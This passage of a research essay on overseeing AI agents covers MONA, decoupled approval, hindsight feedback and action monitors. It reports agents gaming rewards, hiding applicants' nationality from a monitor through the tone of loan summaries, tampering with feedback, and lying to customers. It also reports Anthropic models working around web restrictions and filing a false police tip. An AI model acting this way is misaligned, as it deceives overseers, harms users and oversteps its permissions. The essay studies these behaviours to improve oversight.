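aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

In this diagram, sᵢ is the situation that the action directly affects. Because every later reward rⱼ counts, the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i onwards. With MONA, the only paths that end in a reward that counts are

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ

The agent will also receive later rewards, but they don't affect its choice of aᵢ. It therefore has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but not anything later.

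The incentive to control the current approval is a weakness, because an agent can raise its approval by making an action look better than it is. The theorem also concerns what the training objective rewards, which may differ from the goals a trained model learns. Finally, the theorem does not rule out hacks that begin by accident. If the first half of a hack happens to look good to the overseer, a MONA agent may take that step for the approval and then be in a position to complete the hack.

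### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward for the second step could influence what the agent learned to do in the first.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward depended on how many of those ten tests it passed.

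One of the problems asks whether a triangle is isosceles. An agent could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "true" would pass. Ordinary training taught the agent this kind of trick. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but did better on the held-back tests.

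Easy tests get the same score as varied ones, so under MONA the agent gains nothing by choosing them. Ordinary training, by contrast, also credits the easy tests with the later reward for the program. The MONA agents did try easy tests during training, so they had the chance to learn this strategy. However, the set-up was somewhat artificial, because the model was already good at programming. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had to tell it that it was a "bad programmer", which they believe affected its learning in subtle ways.

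The same model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised direct and indirect mentions of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time.

The agent with ordinary training scored almost perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality, yet it received almost no penalties from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an English teacher with the same figures, it wrote that the income left "very little disposable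 income". In the data, only the Welsh applicant deserved the loan. The MONA agent scored about 70 per cent, the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

This result shows that ordinary training can teach a model to hide information from a monitor, but not that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still encoded the information instead of stating it. The researchers think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

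In a grid world, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent receives 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. This earns more reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised and how accurate the approval was. They took the approval from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, then added noise. With accurate approval, the agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents that optimised further ahead learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, an agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, at some horizons the agent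 performed well without blocking the camera.

Looking further ahead does not always help, however. In a small example that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A developer therefore can't assume that each extra step of foresight improves performance by a predictable amount.

The researchers also built a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and in some runs used their opening bids as a code for how much they could pay, but they always went back to competing. MONA agents competed too, so the experiment could not show a benefit from MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the learning set-up, which had to update two agents over long episodes.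 An incentive to hack doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to hack during training.

### Costs and remaining failures

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty for long programs reduced the reward for doing this, but MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to choose steps that are small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to cause unacceptable harm by themselves, which may be difficult for very capable agents.

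MONA may also make an agent less useful. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, and an agent trained with MONA will rarely learn such moves, whether brilliant or harmful. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people might be unable to evaluate.

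This trade-off is hard to measure from the three experiments because the researchers designed each task to contain a hack that earns reward. On a task without one, ordinary training would have a clearer advantage. Farquhar and colleagues say they tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get ordinary multi-step training to work on language models at the time. The main team has since moved on to other work and invited others to continue.

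### Approval is still a forecast

Although MONA ignores later results, its approval is an estimate of future usefulness, so it is a value-style score. Farquhar and colleagues make this exact for an idealised case. Suppose the approval equals the value of the next state s′ if an expert policy μ took over from there. With no discounting, the reward for a step is then

rᴵ(s, a) + E[V^μ(s′)] = Q^μ(s, a)

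This reward is the action value of the step, assuming the expert completes the task from there. A MONA agent that maximises it does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action from which the expert would be expected to do best. MONA can therefore outperform simple imitation of the expert.

A Monte Carlo label is based on what happened when a model finished the task, while approval is based on what the overseer expects to happen. Whether a score forecasts success is a separate question from whose forecast it is, although people often treat "process-based" feedback as if it settled both.

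| Step score | Does it forecast success? | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo label | Yes | The results of completions |
| Approval in MONA | Yes | The overseer's expectations |
| Legitimacy score | No | The rules and what the agent knew |

In the ticket example, the Monte Carlo estimate for the invented emergency is 0.875. An overseer who cares only about cancelling the ticket, and who knows how easily the software accepts excuses, would give it a similar score. An overseer who wrongly believes that the software checks medical claims might give it 0.1. Neither overseer considers whether the lie is permitted, so the second would steer the agent away from it only because of a mistake about the software.

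The overseer can make the forecast in several ways. It can ask whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task itself. This is one of the safest options, but it excludes any plan that the overseer could not carry out. It can instead predict how useful the step would be if the agent continued, which allows more plans because judging a plan is usually easier than making one. Or it can rely on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in such a market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable. (If the approval comes from simulated results, multi-step hacking can also return.)

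The overseer's forecast changes which policy is best only because the training is myopic. If a developer added the forecast to ordinary training as potential-based shaping, the best policy would stay the same. But a MONA agent maximises the reward for each step separately, so a step that the overseer rates poorly remains a poor choice even if it would have led to success.

### Approving only of permitted steps

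An overseer can combine its forecast with a check on whether the step is permitted, for example by scoring every permitted step at its expected success and every forbidden step at −1. In the ticket example, even the truthful referral would then score higher than a lie, at 0 rather than −1.

Myopic training makes this kind of check easier to enforce. Suppose the overseer gives the identity check 0.2 and the lie 0, and the software cancels the ticket only at a later step. A MONA agent chooses the check because its rating is higher. An agent in ordinary training adds the success it expects later, which brings the check to 0.7 and the lie to 0.875, so it lies. To prevent this in ordinary training, the overseer must rate the check more than 0.375 above the lie, the same threshold as for the penalties discussed earlier, while under MONA the overseer only has to rate the check higher.

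The overseer must still recognise the lie, which is a single-step hack, but in this case it only has to compare the agent's entry with what the customer said. It also has to do some forecasting, because the agent needs a reason to prefer permitted steps that make progress.

In the two language-model experiments, the first-step rewards were closer to legitimacy scores than the definition of MONA suggests, although Farquhar and colleagues describe them as predictions of usefulness. The model that graded the tests checked only whether each one was valid and correct, and the loan monitor checked only for a forbidden kind of information. Neither estimated how much the step would help with the next one. These checks were sufficient because the model being trained could already write usable tests and summaries. The experiments therefore show that a limited check on conduct can work under myopic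 training when the same check fails under ordinary training. They do not show that an overseer's forecasts can guide an agent through a long task. Only the grid-world experiment tested a real forecast, and the researchers calculated it from a policy they already knew to be good.

### The case against myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might still choose a single action that commits it to a long-term plan of its own. They trace this concern largely to discussions like that of Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training has large costs and no clear safety benefit. His first argument is about usefulness:

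1. A myopic agent learns nothing from later rewards, so its approval must already include the long-term value of each action.
2. To supply that value, the supervisor must predict how the action will lead to a good result.
3. In ordinary training, the supervisor only has to recognise a good result when it arrives.
4. Myopic training therefore needs a much more capable supervisor, perhaps one more intelligent than the agent.

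Ngo's example is AlphaGo, whose designers only had to specify what counts as winning. He estimates that the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. An email can be similarly hard to judge, but in ordinary training, a supervisor who can't tell whether it was a good idea can give it no reward and wait for the reply.

Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of *MONA*, replied that somebody always has to predict the long-term effects of actions, because nobody can wait a century to give feedback. He would rather people made that prediction than an agent whose idea of a good result they can't trust. He also expected overseers to become more capable than the agents they train by working with AI assistants or listening to two AI systems debate, so an agent could exceed unaided human ability and still be less capable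 than its overseer.

Shah also doubted that people judge actions mainly by forecasting results. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he didn't think they decide this by adding up the consequences. This reply is strongest where the overseer is enforcing a rule. A supervisor doesn't need to predict what the software will do to know that an agent must not invent a medical emergency. The reply is weaker for Go or scientific research, where rules exclude few moves and good ones are hard to find.

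Ngo's second argument is that any approval function has an equivalent in ordinary training. Let M(s, a) be the approval for an action. A designer can define the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is taken over the actions available in the next state. If an agent maximises this reward over the whole task, its best action values are exactly M, as substituting M into the standard equation for action values confirms. The best policy is therefore the same as for a myopic agent that maximises M. Since both agents do well by working out the same quantity, Ngo sees no reason to expect the myopic one to think less about the long term.

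The equivalent reward subtracts in advance the approval the agent could earn at the next step. Suppose γ is 1, the overseer gives a lie 0, and the agent could earn 1 by confessing at the next and last step. The converted reward for the lie is 0 − 1 = −1. Confessing then earns 1, which brings the total to 0, the same as the approval for the lie. A designer could hardly write such a reward without first knowing the approval for every action.

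Shah accepted that the two methods could have the same best policy, and that myopic training does not necessarily produce a model that thinks only about the present. He thought the benefit arises when people make mistakes. A small error in a reward for results can make a catastrophic strategy score highest, but he thought a small error in approval was unlikely to do so. Another reply was that the equivalence does not show that a policy seeks power, because even random scores for actions have an equivalent reward, and nobody would conclude that a random policy seeks power.

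The *MONA* experiments support Shah's practical point, since myopic training gave better behaviour than ordinary training with the flawed rewards the researchers wrote. They don't contradict Ngo's equivalence, because they used the same rewards with both methods, while his equivalence requires changing the rewards along with the method. Ngo also limits the equivalence to agents that cannot influence the training process. When agents can influence it, he agrees that an ordinary agent has more reason than a myopic one to seek out situations where its reward is too high.

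His third argument is that predicting an agent's plan may expose the supervisor to manipulation. Suppose a myopic agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor must predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed, it contains the propaganda, which may persuade the supervisor to approve the first paragraph. If it is too vague to contain the propaganda, Ngo argues, predictions like it will also be too vague for judging other long plans. For example, a supervisor who trains an agent to build a rocket must be able to see months in advance why a particular bolt is needed.

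This argument assumes that an overseer can judge a plan only by imagining its details. An editor can reject a plan for propaganda after reading a one-line summary. But an editor may miss propaganda that nobody has summarised honestly, and *MONA* proves that the agent has an incentive to increase its current approval by any means. Commenters also argued that many separate judgements would all have to go wrong before a dangerous plan could succeed. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent if the overseer asks the same question each time and has the same blind spots. His answer is persuasive if the overseer only forecasts, but less so if the overseer also checks each step against fixed rules, because a forbidden step stays forbidden even when the forecast is misleading.

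### How much an auditor has to know

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, examined a version of the same proposal that he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In this version, an AI system works on a project, such as designing a cheaper distance sensor for cars. It thinks in isolation, prints a proposed next step, and waits while people carry it out. Occasionally, people audit a random proposal without carrying it out and use their verdict to train the system. The training signal never comes from a sequence of real actions and their consequences.

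The system may think for five hours in a way that nobody can follow before it proposes to send an email, so a readable proposal doesn't guarantee that the reasoning behind it is harmless. This differs from Ought's approach, which Byrnes thinks depends on limiting how much of the work is hidden.

Byrnes agrees that the method prevents one way a system could learn to seek power. In ordinary training, a system that wasn't seeking power might gain money or influence by chance, do better as a result, and learn to seek more. Training that never rewards an action's real consequences can't strengthen this habit. The system may still learn to write misleading explanations that please its auditors, but Byrnes considers that much less dangerous than learning to escape their control.

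He thinks a second problem remains, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matched its rewards during training but differs from what the designers wanted. Auditors approve of steps they expect to have good effects, so a system that predicts their verdicts well will also learn to predict those effects. It may come to care about the effects themselves, and training will strengthen that concern as long as it helps the system earn approval. The system might then act on it in a new situation where approval no longer matters to it, and a correction after that could come too late.

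Byrnes also expects the method to make capable systems much less useful. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it tempers its bolts at. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who has not followed the project can't tell. To train the system well, the auditor must distinguish the one useful proposal from a thousand that look similar, because the system does not itself aim for the project to succeed. In the worst case, the auditor would have to repeat much of the project. The problem is worst for steps that gather information, since their value depends on what the system does not yet know.

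In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that MONA is the same idea and gave a more hopeful example about a simpler task. An overseer of an agent booking a restaurant table might wrongly approve a click on the menu. At the next step, the overseer can see the history and approve going back, so the agent wastes a little time but still books the table. This works because the mistake is visible and easy to reverse. The example doesn't resolve the aeroplane case, where the auditor may never learn that a proposal was useless.

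Byrnes's objection applies to the part of approval that depends on forecasting success. An auditor needs to understand the whole design to know whether a question about bolts will help. But the auditor needs only the rules and the relevant part of the record to know whether the system may contact the supplier, or whether the email describes the project truthfully. The drawbacks of approval-based oversight therefore depend on how much forecasting developers ask of the overseer. They are smallest for clear rules about conduct and largest for long, original projects in which only the finished result shows which steps were worth taking.

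## Whether the grader should see the result

In hindsight grading, the overseer looks at the finished result before grading the agent's steps. Foresight grading uses only what was known when the agent acted. Hindsight gives the grader more information, and the result may be the only way to tell which steps were worth taking, but people who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge the decision itself.

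### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

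The students knew the risk in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the death. Across seven such pairs, the version that ended well scored 0.70 higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9 per cent. In the rest they gave equal ratings, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey distinguish this outcome bias from hindsight bias, in which people who know a result overestimate how likely it was beforehand. They stated the probabilities to try to rule out hindsight bias as the cause.

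Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but even the 44 who said it should not gave higher ratings after a success (1.71, against 0.96 after a failure). This replication used a single scenario. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found the same bias in 46 participants' judgements of parents' decisions, on all four of its dilemmas.

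Language models that act as judges may have a related weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests seven of them against a catalogue of biases that includes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge grades only on whether the final result is correct and ignores faulty reasoning steps. This differs somewhat from outcome bias, because the judge overlooks a real mistake, whereas in the heart case the rating changes even though there is no mistake. A direct test for outcome bias would show a judge the same agent steps with two different endings and compare the grades.

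### Why simulated results brought reward hacking back

A grader that calculates scores from results doesn't have this human bias, but it can still teach an agent the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with their loan task, where MONA had kept the agent from hiding the applicant's nationality in its summary. They then changed the source of approval by giving each summary to a frozen model (one that training no longer changes), letting it make the loan decision, and using the result as the summary's approval.

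The agent quickly relearned how to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too.

The reward in this task explains why. A decision earns 1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't. A decision-maker who relies on cash flow is right 70 per cent of the time and earns

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

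on average. Nationality predicts every label. In the ideal case, where a favourable tone always marks the right nationality and the frozen model always follows the tone, the average is 1. A coded summary then receives 0.6 more approval than a neutral one. The frozen model need not know that a code exists, since it only has to accept applicants who sound promising. Myopic training removes the agent's incentive to cooperate with its own later self, but not its incentive to steer whoever finishes the task.

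A Monte Carlo label is built the same way, with the completer in place of the frozen model. An agent trained on such labels is rewarded for setting the completer up to pass the outcome test, even by a method the designers would reject. Replacing the completer with a person only partly helps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer who finishes the task in a simulator will not complete a hack that would never occur to them, but the agent can nudge them into completing one without their noticing. If the agent itself finishes the task in a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary training.

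The danger comes from combining a flawed outcome test with a score that lets the agent work towards passing it. The loan labels were biased by design, so a summary could earn approval by helping the frozen model to discriminate. With fair labels, helping the model to decide correctly would have been closer to what the designers wanted. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every use of results is harmful.

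### What decoupled approval removes

An action's results can also affect its grade by changing the feedback itself, so an agent that can alter its own scores may learn to do that instead of its task. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to prevent this. In each state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the overseer about the other, k. Training then uses the overseer's answer to make k more or less likely.

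Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. It currently does each half the time.

| Feedback on average | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer rates the action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Overseer rates a separate query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the second row, tampering inflates both scores by the same amount, because the agent tampers half the time no matter which action it asks about. Work therefore keeps its lead of 1. The general proof uses the same fact. If δ(s, k) is the true approval and c is the amount that tampering adds, the average update under a standard training method is

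E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)]

Here ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which training changes the model to make k more likely. The term containing c is the product of two averages because the action and the query are independent. The average of ∇log π is always zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so the term is zero and the tampering drops out.

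Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. An agent with ordinary training tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and collected almost no apples. Myopic training on approval reduced tampering to 18 per cent with one learning algorithm and 26 per cent with another. Decoupling reduced it further, to 6 and 12 per cent. An agent trained on feedback it could not alter, which had nothing to gain from tampering, also disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes.

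A detector that penalised tampering did not work. It had detected every case of tampering by an agent that was not trained against it, but an agent that was trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and escaped detection in 46 per cent of episodes.

The proof requires tampering to affect all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because some actions raise only their own ratings. For example, an agent that persuades its overseer that flattery is useful raises only the score of flattery. The overseer must also judge actions whose results it never sees, which makes accurate approval harder. In the experiment, a network trained on secure rewards supplied that approval.

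Decoupling would not have fixed the loan task, because the problem was in the labels. The feedback accurately reflected how the frozen model's decisions compared with those labels, and nobody altered it on its way to the agent.

### The case for showing consequences

Foresight has its own weakness, which is that the agent can influence what the grader expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, examined chatbots that advise shoppers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a conversation when it ends. They don't yet know whether the product they chose meets their needs, so the rating depends on what the chatbot has led them to believe. In simplified notation, the two ways of valuing a conversation are

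foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the rater's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world

where s is the state of the world and U(s) is how well the user fares in it. The chatbot can change the rater's beliefs by what it says. It can't change the world model in this way if that model never reads the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot lies and leaves the customer 90 per cent sure that a set qualifies, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. The honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0, so immediate ratings favour the lie. Once the customer learns the resolution, the lie is worth −1, so later ratings favour the honest answer.

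Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons in which a larger language model played the customer. One version rated the conversation immediately, and the other rated it after seeing the simulated result of its purchase. The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training feedback | Customer's rating | Real benefit to the customer |
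|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After results simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The last row matters because a developer may have no better world model than the model being trained. That model's simulations were less accurate, but the chatbot still gained little by misleading the customer.

Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in the two ways. Their immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for hindsight training. After they learned whether their purchases met the requirements, the ratings were 2.65 for RLHF and 3.71 for hindsight training, so people could not detect the difference until they saw the results. With RLHF, 64 per cent regretted their decision, compared with 23 per cent with hindsight training. The study provides little evidence about long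 tasks, because the answers were prepared in advance and every task was a purchase with a stated requirement.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback addresses flattery, a single-step hack, but risks encouraging multi-step ones. They would keep foresight feedback and catch flattery with better oversight. The two experiments are compatible because the result gives the grader different information in each. In the shop, it shows whether the chatbot's claim was true, and the outcome measure rewards what the customer needs. In the loan task, it shows only whether the decision matched a biased label.

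Grading with hindsight also penalises false claims more reliably than unsupported ones. In some of the shopping tasks, the chatbot's information lists a feature as "not specified". Suppose a television has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the requirement. A chatbot that says it does will score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average if the customer buys it, while one that admits it doesn't know will score 0 if the customer buys nothing. Grading by results would therefore teach the chatbot to bluff whenever the odds are good enough, even though each bluff misstates what it knows.

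### An overseer who learns from experience

An overseer that doesn't look at the result of the current step is still influenced by past results, because its forecasts come from experience. Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, discussed this problem online with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment. Dai asked why an overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an agent that never took them would be less capable than its competitors.

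Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve such an action based on the action's track record. Christiano agreed that people often have to rely on knowing that "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past". But he added that an overseer that reasons this way can bring back the risks of hindsight, even if it never sees the result of the action it is rating.

Dai doubted that this risk was special to AI training. In his example, he defends a computer network using an imperfect attack detector. One of the measures he tries happens to make the detector wrongly report no attack. Judging by results, he uses that measure more. Nobody has tried to deceive him, and he has made the decision himself. The example also conflicted with Christiano's earlier claim that when overseers make sophisticated decisions themselves, they understand why those decisions work.

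Dai is right that the mistake doesn't require an AI, but a larger search makes it more likely. If one measure in 10,000 gets past the detector, a person who tries 20 has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one. A training process that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one and then reinforce it. Dai also noted in another discussion that an agent may exploit a flaw in its overseer without meaning to, because training favours any line of thought that happens to trigger a high rating. An overseer can therefore learn more safely from results that the agent in training did not produce, such as the record of human engineers, than from the agent's own successes.

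### A careful failure and a careless success

Two invented steps show what each kind of grader gets wrong. As in the earlier example, an agent needs approval to delete a folder if the chance of permanent loss is above 1 per cent. A careful agent checks the backup and finds it sound, which leaves a risk of 0.1 per cent, so it deletes the folder. The backup disk fails that night and the user loses a year's work. A careless agent deletes a similar folder without checking the backup or asking for approval, although the risk is 5 per cent given what it knows. The folder turns out to hold only temporary files.

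| What the grader does | Careful deletion | Careless deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the real result | Failure | Success |
| Completes the task eight times from the restored state | Almost always 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Forecasts success from what the agent knew | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Applies the rule to what the agent knew | Proper | Improper |

A grader that relies on a single result would mark the good step as bad and the bad step as good. Repeated completions correct the first mistake, because the disk rarely fails. They don't correct the second, because restoring the state also restores the folder with the same harmless contents, so the careless agent is lucky every time. To remove this luck, a simulator would have to vary the facts that the agent didn't know, including what was in the folder.

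An accurate forecast ranks the steps correctly, but by such a small margin that a modest reward for speed could reverse the ranking. An overseer who forecasts from experience may rank them wrongly even without that reward. Twenty careless deletions will all end well 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), and an overseer who has seen only those twenty may conclude that the check is a waste of effort.

The foresight grader has an advantage here only because it can see whether the agent checked. If the careless agent reports a check it never made, and the grader has only that report, the grader will rate both steps 0.999. A later loss would then be useful, because it would give the grader a reason to look for the missing check.

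### Which later facts are evidence

Baron and Hershey explain that a judge can reasonably take an outcome into account when the judge lacks information that only the decision-maker had. A bad outcome can then be a clue to what the decision-maker knew or ignored, and it is especially useful when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the judge. If the judge already has all the relevant information, the outcome adds nothing.

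The numbers in the folder example show how large the difference can be. Suppose a grader knows that half of all deletions follow a check, but can't tell which. If a deletion causes a loss, the probability that the agent skipped the check rises from 50 per cent to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98 per cent

If nothing is lost, the probability of carelessness falls only to 49 per cent. A success is therefore almost no evidence of care, though a loss is strong evidence of carelessness. If a reliable log shows that the agent made the check, the grader learns nothing more from the loss about whether it did.

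Some facts that come to light later bear on the step itself, and others are luck.

| What the grader learns later | What it shows | Effect on the step's grade |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion command also wiped a shared drive that the agent had listed in it | What the agent did | Lower |
| The log contains no trace of the check the agent reported | The agent's report was false | Lower |
| A note the agent had opened said that the folder was the only copy | What the agent knew | Lower |
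| The backup disk failed the following night | A later accident | None |
| The unchecked folder held only temporary files | A fact the agent didn't know | None |

A grader who discovers a hidden side effect can decide how to use it by asking whether it changes the account of what the agent did, said, knew or should have checked. If a shared drive disappeared because of a software fault the agent couldn't have anticipated, the discovery changes the outcome grade but not the legitimacy score. If the agent named the drive in its command, the discovery helps show what the agent did, so it can also affect the legitimacy score.

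Knowing this distinction doesn't protect people from outcome bias. The 44 participants who rejected the use of outcomes still showed it. It is safer to record a grade for the step before revealing the result. The grader may change the grade afterwards only by naming a fact about the step that was missing before. Aiyer and colleagues recommend a similar separation for scientific journals, because reviewers have favoured manuscripts with positive results over otherwise identical ones without them. Some journals now review a study's methods before anyone knows its findings. Separate process and outcome labels serve the same purpose for agents, provided the grader settles the process label before seeing the outcome.

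A result can also justify a new rule without changing an old grade. Baron and Hershey note that decision-makers learn from outcomes about the odds in similar cases. If backup disks fail more often than anyone thought, the company may require two backups from now on. The same deletion would then break the new rule, but the careful agent's deletion was still proper under the rule and the information it had at the time.

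## Monitoring the actions of deployed agents

A monitor that blocks actions in a live system has to judge each one before anyone knows how it will turn out. An offline monitor can use hindsight, but, like a count of corrupt successes, it comes too late to stop the actions it reviews. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect. Mistakes and unauthorised actions don't always overlap, so what a monitor catches depends on whether it judges actions by their expected success or by their legitimacy.

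### Harm, permission and usefulness

A monitor can check whether an action is likely to cause harm, whether it is permitted, and whether it serves the task. The answers differ for these invented actions by a programming agent.

| Proposed action | Likely to cause harm? | Permitted? | Serves the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same tests again with nothing changed | No | Yes | No |
| Delete a live database that the user has named and asked it to delete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
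| Use a colleague's password, found in a file, to read a harmless log | No | No | Yes |
| Send the project's passwords to an address found on a web page | Yes | No | No |

An expected-success score roughly measures whether an action serves the task. A monitor that checks only this would stop the last action, which is typical of an agent following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. It would approve the use of the colleague's password, because the log helps the agent finish. A harm monitor, which forecasts damage instead of success, would approve it too, because reading one log damages nothing. Only the permission monitor, which applies a legitimacy score, would flag it.

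### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of similar behaviour by Anthropic's models on real websites that year. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases it had found minimal.

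Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping". If stopping means failure and the workaround might succeed, the workaround has a positive advantage. A monitor that scored expected success would rate these actions above stopping. A harm monitor would probably allow the URL shorteners and perhaps the paid data, but it might well stop the commands on someone else's server, since nobody could be sure beforehand that the damage would be small. A permission monitor would flag all of these actions, whatever the damage.

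The best-known case is harder to classify. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was working through randomly chosen web pages, inventing an example task for each and carrying it out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the site contained no description of a suspect. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

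A harm monitor might have let the tip through because one message in a web form rarely does damage, though a convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The tip also served the task, which was to find something to do on the page and do it. Whether it was permitted depends on how the monitor treats actions the instructions don't mention. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, or sending personal data or destructive content, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that allows whatever the instructions don't forbid could have passed the tip, while one that requires the user to have authorised the action would have blocked it. A check for honesty would also have blocked it,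 because the model had seen nobody on that street.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### How Claude Code decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already uses the stricter reading of permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides which tool calls may run without the user's approval. Claude Code sorts the calls by how much damage they could do. Built-in tools that only read or search files run unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a language model that acts as a classifier.

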